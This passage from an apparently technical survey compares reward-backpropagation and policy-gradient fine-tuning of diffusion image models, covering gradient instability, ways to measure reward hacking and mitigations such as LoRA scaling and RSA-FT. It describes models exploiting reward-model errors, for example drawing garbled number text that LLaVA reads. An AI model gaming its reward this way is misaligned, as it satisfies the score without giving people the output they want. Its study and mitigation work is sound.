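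Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients for different truncation lengths and found that for K above 30, the gradient is nearly orthogonal to the K = 1 gradient. The growth in gradient length is enough to explain this, so it need not mean that early and late steps call for opposite changes. The K = 1 gradient is one term of the longer sum. If the other terms add up to a vector ten times as long in an orthogonal direction, the angle is 84 degrees. A DRaFT-50 update then still contains the last step's correction, but only as a small part of the total.

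### What one oversized gradient does to the optimizer

Both papers used optimizers from the Adam family, which divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Making all gradients 1,000 times as large would therefore hardly change the updates. The damage comes from gradients that are much larger than the others.

Suppose that a weight's gradient is usually 1 and that one batch produces a gradient of 100. With the settings Clark and colleagues used, the running average covers about ten updates, and the typical size is estimated over about 1,000. The outlier raises the typical size to about 3.3 and moves the weight about as far as 30 ordinary updates would. The model can then be slow to recover, because the inflated typical size shrinks later updates, which are still less than half their normal size 1,000 updates later.

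Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, should prevent this. Clark and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.001 to 1,000 with PickScore as the reward. With K = 50, the tightest clipping improved training substantially, but shorter chains still did better. With K = 1, the threshold made almost no difference. Both results fit the Adam explanation. A threshold below every gradient's norm gives every batch's gradient the same length, which removes outliers, and Adam compensates for the smaller scale. With K = 1, there are probably few outliers to remove.

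### Why the two papers disagree

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained AlignProp with a learning rate of 0.001 on 2,400 prompts. Clark and colleagues used the much larger HPSv2 training set and a learning rate that fell from 0.0002 to 0.00002 during training. They also clipped gradients in every experiment, whereas the AlignProp paper doesn't mention clipping. A gradient outlier would therefore have moved AlignProp's weights at least five times as far. This may explain why full backpropagation collapsed in the AlignProp experiments but only learned slowly in Clark and colleagues'.

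Training length probably explains more of the difference at K = 1. DRaFT's runs used 160,000 images each. AlignProp's ablation compares all settings after 100 epochs, so a setting that learns more slowly per update scores lower even if it would catch up with more training. Comparing by epochs also doesn't account for the extra computation needed to backpropagate through more steps.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods by giving each two hours on four A100 GPUs. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a clipping threshold of 0.1. On HPSv2.1, DRaFT-LV reached 39.0, DRaFT-10 reached 37.6 and AlignProp reached 34.0. This supports short chains when computing time is limited, but AlignProp might have improved with more time.

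Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, trained on 45 animal prompts and found that backpropagating through one step (K = 1) eventually became unstable. Clark and colleagues had used the same learning rate, 0.0004, and a similar set of prompts, but found K = 1 more efficient than backpropagating through more steps. The learning rate therefore can't explain every disagreement, and no experiment has varied these settings one at a time.

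K = 1 may also be too few steps for some tasks, even when training is stable. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes a video generator, reports overall scores of 53.16, 54.36, 55.05 and 55.38 for K = 1 to 4, while peak memory rose from 56 GB to 75 GB. The last gain is close to the variation between repeated runs, so most of the benefit came from the second and third steps.

### Two failures that both get called collapse

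Backpropagating through many denoising steps can make the optimization unstable. The gradient norm spikes, the weights change abruptly, and the reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is a different kind of collapse, in which the reward keeps rising because the model produces the same image for every prompt, and the reward model overrates that image.

Clark and colleagues' animal runs belong to the second kind, since the score kept rising as the images became alike. AlignProp's two-epoch collapse is harder to classify. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe it as over-optimization of the reward, but they don't report the reward during that run. DRaFT-50 used essentially the same gradient and raised HPSv2 by only 3.4 points in 10,000 updates, so it seems less likely that AlignProp successfully exploited the reward so quickly. The collapse could also be a mixture of the two kinds, in which one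 oversized update pushes the model into a state where it ignores the prompt.

Wang and colleagues show a clearer case of instability on FLUX.1-dev with LeapAlign, a 2026 method that replaces the long chain with two large jumps and backpropagates through them. The jumps end at a different point from the real image, and the training reward collapsed when this mismatch became very large. The reward model's errors can't explain the collapse, because exploiting them would have raised the reward.

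The distinction between reward hacking and collapse from exploding gradients matters when comparing reward backpropagation with policy gradients. The policy-gradient formula treats the latents as fixed data and contains no product of Jacobians, so policy gradients can't explode in this way. Counting every collapse as reward hacking would make reward backpropagation look more prone to hacking than it is.

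### Removing the product of Jacobians

DRTune, the method that Wu and colleagues introduced, keeps early steps in the gradient but removes the long product. It applies a stop-gradient to the latent that enters the network at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t), c, t)$$

The images stay the same, but the Jacobian shrinks to $a_t I$, a plain number times the identity. The gradient then becomes a weighted sum with one term per step:

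$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

The weight $w_t$ depends only on the noise schedule. Since no term depends on the derivatives of any other step, DRTune can pick K evenly spaced steps from the whole chain and skip the rest. It also jumps early to the clean image, as ReFL does, to save time.

The stop-gradient also helped existing methods. Backpropagation through all the steps raised the reward only with the stop-gradient, and AlignProp needed about half as many updates with it to reach a similar reward. In the two-hour comparison, DRTune scored 40.6 on HPSv2.1 while training only five steps per update.

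The methods differed most on a reward for left–right symmetry, which measures how much an image differs from its mirror image, so lower is better. DRTune reached 0.06, while the other methods stayed between 0.73 and 0.78. The early steps fix the layout of an image, so the last few can't make the two halves match. AlignProp does train the early steps, but it was too slow to benefit in two hours.

Dou and colleagues derived Shortcut Diffusion Optimization (SDO) from an algorithm that guesses all the latents at once and refines them together until they stop changing. Differentiating only the last refinement gives a gradient nearly the same as DRTune's, a sum that SDO estimates from one random step per update. The gradient norm stayed stable at every depth, and training took about half as long as with AlignProp.

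Dropping the product makes the gradient inaccurate, because the gradient then ignores how a change at one step alters the network's later predictions. Lee and colleagues describe full DRaFT as unbiased and note that DRaFT-K gives earlier steps no reward signal. DRTune and SDO give those steps an approximate signal. Dou and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ measures how slowly the joint refinement converges. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the error is at most 11% of the largest possible gradient, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. They infer that $\lambda$ is small from the fast convergence of parallel samplers.

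The approximation may also make reward hacking worse. In the simplified model of the data manifold described earlier, later denoising steps filter out the part of the gradient that points away from realistic images. This filtering depends on the network's Jacobians, which DRTune and SDO discard. Wang and colleagues found that keeping one Jacobian, scaled down, gave a higher training reward than keeping none or keeping it at full strength. They didn't test whether it also reduced hacking.

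Stable gradients did not prevent reward hacking. Dou and colleagues still saw the images lose diversity, especially with the aesthetic score. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, DRTune reached an average aesthetic score of 10.36 on a scale whose highest possible human rating is 10, so at least 0.36 points of that average must be error. Wu and colleagues report that over-optimized models can produce poor images with very high aesthetic scores, and they stopped their largest run early for this reason.

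### Late steps and visible artifacts

A small K avoids exploding gradients but concentrates the training signal on the last steps, which determine texture and colour. Shen and colleagues tested whether this encourages reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore using only the early steps (the noisiest quarter of the noise levels), only the late steps (the cleanest quarter), or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators saw one image from each model and marked the worst as hacked if it looked too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. They marked images from the late-step model far more often than images from the early-step model, and they also marked a considerable share of images from the model trained on all steps.

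The test measures only relative damage, because the annotators picked the worst of three images. The three models may also have reached different PickScore values, in which case the model trained on late steps might simply have progressed further. Still, the result fits the weaknesses of reward models. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple ones and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. Late steps can easily produce all three.

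Even with K = 1, the damage also reaches earlier steps, because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights for only part of sampling and found that the weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially, although training had used the gradient from just the last few steps.

### Picking K and watching the first updates

For a reward that depends on style or general appearance, K between 1 and 5 is a sensible start. Wu and colleagues found that DRTune worked best when K was about a tenth of the sampling steps, or 2 to 5 for 20 to 50 steps. For a reward that depends on layout, such as symmetry, the K steps should be spread over the whole chain, with a stop-gradient on the network's input. Ordinary backpropagation through more than about ten steps is hard to justify, since it uses more computation and gave lower scores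 in most comparisons.

The reward model should score the finished image if possible. ReFL scores a one-step guess at that image. When Wang and colleagues replaced the guess with the finished image on FLUX.1-dev, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 39.3 to 39.9. Scores from ImageReward and PickScore, which they had not trained on, also rose.

Monitoring has to start with the first update. ReFL's over-optimization after 14 updates would be over before a check at update 100, and Wang and colleagues' complete runs lasted only 250 to 300 updates. It helps to save checkpoints every few updates at first and to generate images from the same prompts and starting noise each time. Three signals separate the two kinds of failure:

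- **Gradient norm before clipping.** Occasional values many times the median suggest that the chain is too long. A smaller K, a stop-gradient or tighter clipping should help, as should a lower learning rate.
- **Training reward on the fixed prompts.** A sudden fall points to instability. A smooth rise rules out little, because successful exploitation looks the same.
- **Similarity between images for different prompts.** If the images grow more alike or take on a common colour cast while the reward rises, the model is probably exploiting the reward. Stabilizing the gradient won't fix this and may speed it up.

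## Telling faster hacking from faster learning

The claim that reward backpropagation hacks sooner is incomplete without a measure of "sooner". It can mean after fewer weight updates, reward queries or hours, or at a lower score or a smaller distance from the base model. A method that only learns faster looks worse on the first three measures because it reaches every stage of training earlier, including reward hacking. Score and distance can show whether a method hacks more for the same amount of progress.

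### One pair of runs, five clocks

The animal runs that Clark and colleagues used to compare DRaFT with DDPO show how much the unit matters. At the published batch sizes and training speeds, the two runs compare as follows:

| Clock | DDPO | DRaFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward queries to reach 7.4 | 50,000 | under 250 | over 200 |
| Time to reach 7.4 | about 4 hours on a large TPU pod | about 3 minutes on four TPU chips | about 90 |
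| Weight updates to reach 7.4 | about 780 | about 60 | about 13 |
| Score | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Distance from the base model | not reported | not reported | unknown |

If both models started to deteriorate at exactly 7.4, DRaFT could be said to hack 200, 90 or 13 times sooner, or no sooner at all, depending on how "sooner" is measured.

Comparing the final DRaFT model with the final DDPO model mostly compares how far each run went. DRaFT's small runs lasted 2,000 updates, more than 30 times as many as it needed to reach a score of 7.4. Clark and colleagues saw the images improve and eventually collapse, so the collapse may have come at scores that DDPO never reached in its 50,000 queries. DDPO also collapsed on this reward when Deng and colleagues trained it for 128,000 queries.

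Checkpoints can mislead in the same way. Stable Diffusion starts near 5.7 on these prompts, so DRaFT gains about 0.03 points per update on the way to 7.4, and DDPO about 0.002. With a checkpoint every 100 updates, the DDPO run would gain about 0.2 points between checkpoints, while the DRaFT run would pass 7.4 before its first one. Anyone looking at the saved DRaFT images would see no good stage and might conclude that DRaFT goes straight to hacking.

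### Measuring distance from the base model

Score alone can't distinguish faster hacking from faster learning either, because two models with the same score may have changed by different amounts. The usual measure of change is the KL divergence from the base model, which DPOK uses as its penalty. For any achievable average score, exactly one distribution of images reaches that score with the smallest possible KL divergence. It is the distribution from the earlier formula, proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\exp(r/\eta)$, with $\eta$ chosen to give that average. Two models at this minimum for the same score would generate each image with the same probability, so they would hack equally.

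So if two models have the same score but one hacks more, at least one of them has moved further from the base model than the score required. Extra distance doesn't necessarily mean more hacking, though, because it can be harmless. A policy gradient's updates include a lot of random movement. In the earlier linear example, the total movement from 50,000 images had a cosine of 0.87 with the useful direction. Matching an exact gradient's progress would therefore require moving 15% further, which increases the KL divergence by about a third if it grows with the square of the distance. Measuring training by distance from the base model counts this random drift as wasted movement even if it doesn't visibly change the images.

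The per-step KL divergence is also undefined for a sampler that adds no noise, because it divides by the variance of that noise. Lee and colleagues had this problem with VGG-Flow, a reward-gradient method for flow models, so they measured the squared difference between the two models' denoising steps instead. A comparison between families can avoid the problem by running both fine-tuned models with the same stochastic sampler after training, whichever sampler each method used during training.

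### Maximizing a score has one destination

The case that policy gradients are only slower starts from the objective. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score that any image can get for a prompt. A model that generates images with probability $p(x)$ falls short of it by

$$r_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_p[r] = \int p(x)\,\bigl(r_{\max} - r(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

The integrand is never negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the model puts all its probability on images that score $r_{\max}$. If only one image has that score, a model with zero shortfall generates it every time. This doesn't depend on how the model learns, so it applies equally to DRaFT and DDPO, with or without clipping.

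The same reasoning explains why Clark and colleagues could not prevent collapse by randomly switching off units in the aesthetic predictor. If $r_m$ is the score with a random set $m$ of units switched off, training maximizes the average of $r_m$ over those sets. That average is still a fixed function of the image, so the model can collapse to the image that maximizes it.

A KL penalty changes the optimum from a single image to the spread-out distribution above for both reward-gradient and policy-gradient methods. In the framework of Lee and colleagues, the two kinds of method have the same target when they use the same penalty, but differ in how accurately they estimate the direction toward it.

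The shared optimum is a weaker argument than it first appears. A real network may be unable to produce the perfect collapsed model, especially if training changes only the LoRA weights. ReFL and DRaFT-K follow approximations of the true gradient, so they may converge to a different model. Most importantly, people stop training long before the end, and two methods with the same optimum can produce different models before they reach it.

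### Two speeds on the same path

In an idealized case, even the path is the same. Suppose that each round of training multiplies every image's probability by $\exp(\delta r)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After $n$ rounds,

$$p_n(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp(n\delta\, r(x))$$

The model's distribution depends on the number of rounds and the step size $\delta$ only through their product, so a learner with a step size 100 times as large passes through the same distributions in a hundredth of the rounds. Stopping after $n$ rounds gives the same model as training to convergence with a KL penalty of weight $\eta = 1/(n\delta)$.

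In a simple example, a base model produces three kinds of image. Ordinary images make up 90% of its output, and good images make up almost all the rest. The reward model correctly scores ordinary images 5 and good images 6. The remaining one image in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward model and scores 8, although people would give it a 3.

| $n\delta$ | Good images | Exploits | Average score | Average true quality |
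|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.01% | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.2% | 5.24 | 5.23 |
| 2 | 44% | 2.4% | 5.51 | 5.39 |
| 3 | 54% | 22% | 6.19 | 5.10 |
| 4 | 24% | 72% | 7.40 | 3.80 |

True quality peaks a little after $n\delta = 2$, when the score is about 5.6. With $\delta = 0.1$ the peak comes at round 22, and with $\delta = 0.001$ at round 2,200. The learner with $\delta = 0.1$ therefore appears to hack 100 times sooner on a graph of quality against rounds, but the two learners' curves coincide when quality is plotted against score.

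The table also shows why early training looks safe. Up to $n\delta = 1$, nearly all of the increase in score reflects a real gain in quality. Between 3 and 4, the score rises faster than at any earlier stage while quality falls by 1.3 points. A slow run that ends at $n\delta = 2$ would look free of hacking only because it had not gone far enough.

If the two methods differ only in speed, fast hacking can be useful. Clark and colleagues argue that finding the gaps between a reward and the behaviour people want is a crucial step in fixing the reward, and that efficient fine-tuning helps to find them. Before a long policy-gradient run, someone could run reward backpropagation for a few minutes to see what the reward model scores too highly.

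### What DDPO learned to exploit

Early work on policy-gradient fine-tuning already showed reward hacking. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* includes a reward for incompressibility, which is higher for images that make larger JPEG files. The model fine-tuned with DDPO on this reward first added sharp edges and fine noise to its images of animals. With more training, it generated only noise.

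That result is only weak evidence against the idea that a policy gradient can't find fine pixel patterns, because noise is an easy pattern to find. Adding noise almost anywhere makes the file larger, so a handful of samples with slightly more or less noise is enough to show which direction increases file size. Fooling a neural network with an invisible pattern is much harder, because the pattern needs the right sign at each of hundreds of thousands of pixels.

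Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT on a differentiable version of the same goal, images that compress poorly, so this is one of the few tasks on which both methods over-optimized the reward. The DRaFT images also had strong high-frequency texture and lost their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms. With the opposite reward, for images that compress well, DDPO removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest, while DRaFT produced single-colour backgrounds and soft foregrounds. The two methods produced much the same images, although their rewards were not identical.

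A second exploit in the DDPO experiments appeared when prompts asked for a specific number of animals and the reward came from LLaVA's description of each image. DDPO learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA read the lettering, and the reward went up. No gradient passed through LLaVA, so the policy gradient found this weakness from scores alone. The base model could already draw garbled text, and images that happened to contain the right letters scored higher.

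Rewards can also change the style of images unintentionally. When DDPO trained on LLaVA's descriptions of animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, nearly all the images became more like cartoons. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* says that pictures of animals doing such things may usually be cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. Only the second would be exploiting the reward model, but the change in the images would look the same in both cases.

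Policy-gradient fine-tuning has still led to reward hacking in newer work. As described earlier, He and colleagues found degraded images after training Flow-GRPO on a text-recognition reward. A milder example comes from the redesigned policy gradient that Lee and colleagues used to reach 0.97 on GenEval. During that run, which included a KL penalty, PickScore, which was not used in training, rose at first and then fell to 22.28, below the base model's 22.67. Under the preference formula, that difference corresponds to a predicted 40% chance, approximately, that people would choose the fine-tuned model's image. The CLIP similarity between image and prompt rose from 0.289 to 0.316. Lee and colleagues point out that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous images that its detector can recognize, so the model seems to have followed prompts better while its images became somewhat less appealing.

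### How a policy gradient could still be safer

The idealized learner updates the probability of every possible image, including those it has never generated, whereas a real policy gradient learns only from its samples. In the three-image example, a run with 256 images per round would take about 39 rounds on average to generate its first exploit. If the exploit were as rare as one image in ten million, a run of 50,000 images would have about a 0.5% chance of generating it, as long as its probability stayed that low. Such a run could increase the share of good images and stop before the exploit had any influence.

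Reward backpropagation can move the model towards an exploit before the model has ever generated it, as long as the score rises along the way. The earlier analysis of the data manifold gives a reason why the score could rise in directions the base model never takes. If so, the two methods would follow different paths, and their curves of quality against score would separate.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning may not always be slower to hack the reward. A reward gradient is local, so it may not reflect that a picture of turtles would score higher with a row of letters above it. If half-formed letters don't raise the score, the gradient won't move the model toward readable ones. A policy gradient needs only a few sampled images with readable letters to pick up this exploit. Each method may therefore find exploits that the other misses, in which case the reward model would determine which method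 hacks sooner.

DDPO's run on ImageReward gives some support to the view that DDPO is safer, since the model still produced high-quality images after 20,000 reward queries. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes the later drop in aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" as over-optimization that is neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The drop may not be hacking, because the aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt. Drawing four wolves instead of one earns no credit for accuracy, and a correct picture of a pack may score lower. But these results only show that DDPO hacks slowly relative to the number of reward queries, which both explanations predict, and the paper leaves the general study of over-optimization to future work.

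### People compare AlignProp with DDPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare the two kinds of method side by side. The workers saw images that two models trained on HPSv2 had made for the same prompt. In one task, workers chose the image whose quality appeared better, and in the other, they chose the image more consistent with the text. Each task collected 500 responses.

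| AlignProp compared with | Opponent's HPSv2 score on test prompts (AlignProp: 33.2) | Chose AlignProp for quality | Chose AlignProp for match with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 28.6 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | – | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 29.3 | 82.4% | 63.6% |

These results rule out one worry about reward gradients, that most of AlignProp's extra gain over DDPO was visible damage to the images. AlignProp gained 4.6 points on the test prompts and DDPO gained 0.7. If most of that difference had been damage, people would have preferred DDPO's images, but they preferred AlignProp's by a wide margin. Reward-gradient methods also differed greatly from each other, since AlignProp beat ReFL almost as clearly as it beat the base model.

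The study doesn't compare the methods at the same score, but it allows a rough check of how closely score gains matched people's preferences. In the preference formula, the difference between two images' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses the higher-scoring one. AlignProp's lead of 4.6 points over the base model should therefore have won about 99% of choices. The actual results, 79.2% and 65.6%, correspond to leads of 1.3 and 0.6 points. By this measure, less than a third of AlignProp's gain in score reflected people's preferences.

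The same method gives an estimate for DDPO, which the study didn't compare directly with the base model. If the odds combine consistently, DDPO's images would beat the base model's about 45% of the time on quality and 52% on match with the text. The margins of error are roughly 8 and 6 percentage points, so neither figure differs clearly from an even split. A real gain of 0.7 points in score would have produced 67%. DDPO's small increase in score brought no detectable benefit, and the estimates give no sign that a point gained by policy gradient is worth more than one gained by reward backpropagation.

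This calculation assumes that HPSv2 scores translate into odds and that the raters judged the same checkpoints whose scores appear in the table. The scores may not translate exactly, and HPSv2 predicts overall preference, while the raters answered separate questions about quality and text. DDPO was also at a disadvantage because it has trouble with large prompt sets. Finally, the raters saw a pair of images for one prompt, so they couldn't tell whether a model draws something similar for every other prompt, and the study could have missed a loss of variety.

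### A second judge for DRaFT

Checking with a held-out reward costs less than using human raters. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PickScore and scored the results with HPSv2. They also trained the model on HPSv2, once with prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data and once with HPSv2's own training prompts.

| Training | HPSv2, all test prompts | HPSv2, photo prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.95 | 27.27 |
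| DRaFT-1 on PickScore | 28.75 | 28.82 |
| DRaFT-LV on PickScore | 28.70 | 29.23 |
| DRaFT-1 on HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 33.32 | 31.88 |
| DRaFT-1 on HPSv2, HPSv2 prompts | 34.67 | 34.00 |

Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by 1.8 points. This put the fine-tuned model above SDXL Base 0.9, a much larger generator that scored 27.73 on the same test. Reward backpropagation evidently improved something that a second reward model also rewards.

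Training on a different reward model raised the HPSv2 score by less than a quarter of the 7.7 points that DRaFT-1 gained by training on HPSv2 directly. Changing the prompts lost much less of the gain, as training on Pick-a-Pic prompts kept 83% of it. Some of the loss from changing the reward model is legitimate, because the two models were trained on different people's choices and may reward different images, but the rest is consistent with hacking.

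Good results on new prompts show that a model has not memorized its training prompts, but they aren't evidence against reward hacking. AlignProp kept 96% of its aesthetic gain on animals it had not trained on, compared with 81% for DDPO. A collapsed model would keep 100%, because it draws the same high-scoring picture for any animal.

A higher held-out reward doesn't rule out hacking either. The DRaFT-1 model trained on PickScore lost diversity and photorealism, yet its HPSv2 score increased even on the photo prompts, where a loss of photorealism should matter most. HPSv2 can't detect a loss of diversity, and it may share some of PickScore's errors.

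None of these experiments used a policy gradient. Training DDPO on PickScore to the same score and then measuring HPSv2 would help compare the two families. An HPSv2 score well above 28.75 would be evidence that DDPO had learned more of what both reward models score highly.

### Does more speed mean more hacking?

Lee and colleagues speed up existing methods and plot the reward against the KL divergence or a similar distance, and in some cases against diversity. Each plot compares a redesigned method with its original version, so none compares a policy gradient with a reward gradient. The plots can still show whether a method's added speed comes with a larger change to the model.

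In these experiments, faster policy-gradient training generally didn't lower the score reached at a given KL divergence. A redesigned version of TempFlow-GRPO raised the aesthetic score faster, with about the same score at any given KL divergence, as expected of a method that only learns faster. A redesigned version of PCPO, another policy-gradient method, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 faster and also reached higher scores at the same KL divergence.

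Reward-gradient methods gave a similar result. Two of them computed the gradient at a one-step guess of the clean image. Lee and colleagues computed it at the finished image instead, and this better estimate sped up training and raised the score at a given distance from the base model. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that faster optimization means more hacking. However, all of these measurements use the training reward, and a model can exploit errors in that reward while staying close to the base model.

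To check for hacking, Lee and colleagues measured diversity with DreamSim, a network that estimates how different two images look to people. At a given reward, the redesigned methods produced images that were about as diverse as the original methods' images, or more diverse. They say their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

A small gap on one distance measure in one run is not enough to call a method safer. In the VGG-Flow results, the full method had a slight advantage on the distance between denoising steps, but a simplified version without the auxiliary network was level or slightly ahead on diversity. The method also varied so much between random seeds that the VGG-Flow paper averages three runs.

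### A fair test

A comparison that separates hacking from learning needs matched scores, and those are attainable. The three methods that Shen and colleagues ran on FLUX.1-dev finished with almost the same score, although they had gained too little for much hacking to occur. A more demanding test would continue until quality clearly falls, along these lines:

1. Use the same base model, reward model, prompts and trainable weights for both methods. The original animal experiments differ in all sorts of ways that affect drift. DDPO trained the full denoising network with a guidance weight of 5. DRaFT trained LoRA weights with a guidance weight of 7.5 and a weight decay that pulls the model back towards the base model.
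2. Run each method with and without the same KL penalty, so that a benefit of the penalty doesn't count as a benefit of the policy gradient.
3. Tune the learning rates separately, and repeat each run with at least three random seeds.
4. Save a checkpoint whenever the score has risen by a fixed amount, such as 0.5 points, instead of after a fixed number of updates. Keep the checkpoints. Lee and colleagues could not compare images from their GenEval run with the original method's because nobody had kept the original models.
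5. Score each checkpoint again on new prompts and fresh noise with one common sampler. A checkpoint saved at the moment its score crosses a threshold may have been lucky, and the noisier method will be lucky more often.
6. At each matched score, measure a held-out reward with a different type of network, the distance from the base model, and diversity both within and across prompts.
7. Ask people to choose between the two models' images without knowing which is which, and show them several images per model so that they can notice repetition. With 500 independent votes, a study has a good chance of detecting a true split of 56 to 44, but not one of 52 to 48. Many votes on a few prompts are worth less than the same number spread over many prompts.

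A simpler test is to train the same model twice using only reward backpropagation, the second time with a tenth of the learning rate, and plot human ratings against the reward score. If ratings start to fall at the same score in both runs, the lower learning rate has only delayed the hacking. If they start to fall at a higher score in the slower run, large updates cause part of the hacking, and smaller updates may partly explain policy-gradient fine-tuning's reputation for resisting it.

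In the full comparison, the most useful single number is the reward score at which human ratings peak. If ratings peak at the same score for both methods and the images are equally good there, the policy gradient only reaches the same result more slowly. If ratings peak at a higher score for the policy gradient, and its images are better there, then it is slower but also protects against that reward model's errors.

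## Keeping the speed of reward gradients while reducing hacking

On FLUX.1-dev, the reward-backpropagation methods ReFL and DRaFT-LV used a twentieth to a thirtieth of the GPU-hours of DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method. Even with a safeguard that doubled the computation per update, they would use at most a tenth of DanceGRPO's GPU-hours. Researchers have used this margin to change the reward, the path of its gradient and the training objective. Other safeguards act on the finished model and need almost no extra computation. Each safeguard addresses only some causes of hacking.

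### Scaling down the LoRA weights

The cheapest remedy is to weaken the fine-tuning after it has finished, by multiplying the LoRA term $BA$ by a number $\alpha$ below 1.

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and used PickScore as the held-out reward. LoRA scaling preserved more of the held-out reward than either alternative. They used a LoRA scale of $\alpha = 0.75$ for the sample images from their model trained on three rewards at once.

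All three remedies keep the model closer to the base model, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Suppose the real improvement grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the damage grows with its square. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.75 then keeps 75% of the improvement and 56% of the damage. An early checkpoint could offer a similar trade, so this calculation doesn't explain why scaling did better. One possible reason, which Clark and colleagues did not test, is that a late checkpoint has learned from more images and at a lower learning rate, so its weights contain less random movement.

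Their KL penalty compared the two models' noise predictions only at the last denoising step, when the layout of the image is already fixed. The result is therefore little evidence about a penalty on the whole denoising path, like DPOK's. Each KL weight also needs its own training run, whereas one finished model is enough to try several values of $\alpha$.

Penalizing every denoising step also has a weakness. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the usual penalty acts on these steps and only indirectly on the images. It can penalize a model for denoising differently even if the distribution of finished images hasn't changed.

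LoRA scaling doesn't slow training and can be applied after any other safeguard. But it loses some of the real improvement, and it can't separate a useful change from a harmful one if both grow at the same rate. The test did not include a model fine-tuned with a policy gradient, although a user could scale that model's LoRA weights in the same way.

### Why dropout and a diversity bonus failed

Clark and colleagues' two attempts to prevent collapse during training on the aesthetic score, described earlier, were less successful. Even with 95% dropout, the predictor had a highest-scoring image, and the diversity bonus increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score.

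The ideal bonus would average the dissimilarity over every pair of images in a batch. To save computation, they paired the batch with its own reverse, so a batch of four gave two comparisons instead of six. They tried measuring dissimilarity by the distance between pixel values and by LPIPS, a network that estimates how different two images look, but neither worked satisfactorily. Such a bonus rewards all differences alike, so exaggerated styles that nobody asked for can increase it.

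Passaro and colleagues use a more specific target. In one version of their method, an image gets extra reward if it helps the model's output match the distribution of the base model's images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on a text-recognition reward. At the same reward, their methods produced images up to 29% more diverse than training with a KL penalty alone did.

No gradient flows through the added reward, so these experiments don't show how that reward would work with reward backpropagation. But they weaken the case that reward gradients are needed, because training was 36 to 41 times as fast as with Flow-GRPO. That speedup is at least as large as reward backpropagation's speedup over DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, although the rewards and base models differ.

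### Climbing the worst nearby score

Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), the method that Kim and Sim propose, targets narrow peaks in the reward. It replaces an image's score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x, c) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert < \rho} r(x + \delta, c)$$

An image on a broad plateau keeps nearly all of its score, while an image on a spike loses much of it. RSA-FT approximates the minimum with one step downhill, as Kim and Sim did when they measured sharpness. It takes such a step both for the image and for the generator's weights, where the idea comes from a technique called sharpness-aware minimization. One update works as follows:

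1. Draw a prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$, and generate an image $x_0$ with the current weights $\theta$.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the image and take a step of length $\rho$ against it: $\delta = -\rho\,\nabla_{x_0} r / \lVert\nabla_{x_0} r\rVert$.
3. Do the same for the weights: $\varepsilon = -\rho_w\,\nabla_\theta r / \lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert$.
4. Generate an image from the same prompt and noise with weights $\theta + \varepsilon$, add $\delta$ to it, and compute the reward gradient there.
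5. Move the original weights $\theta$ in the direction of that gradient.

The optimizer thus follows the uphill direction measured from a slightly worse position. Kim and Sim treat $\varepsilon$ as a constant when they differentiate. If one treats $\delta$ the same way, a short calculation shows what the image step does. Write $H$ for the matrix of the reward's second derivatives. For a small $\rho$,

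$$\nabla r(x + \delta) \approx \nabla r(x) - \rho\,\frac{H\,\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert} = \nabla\left[\,r(x) - \rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert\,\right]$$

The image step therefore raises the score minus a penalty for steepness. If the reward is linear, $H$ is zero and the penalty has no effect on the update, so the many tiny slopes in the earlier pixel example would remain as exploitable as before. The image step can only counter adversarial directions whose slope changes over a short distance. The weight step can still have an effect with a linear reward, because the image is not a linear function of the weights.

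Kim and Sim set both radii to 0.01 after also trying 0.1 and 0.001. If the code measures $\rho$ over all the pixel values, as the formula suggests, a radius of 0.01 spread over a 512 × 512 image changes each colour value by only about 0.003 of a brightness level. It is unclear why such a small change would help much.

One backward pass provides the gradients for steps 2 and 3, so an update needs twice as many generated images and backward passes as in ordinary training, which roughly doubles the computation. Kim and Sim don't report training times.

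### What RSA-FT achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.5

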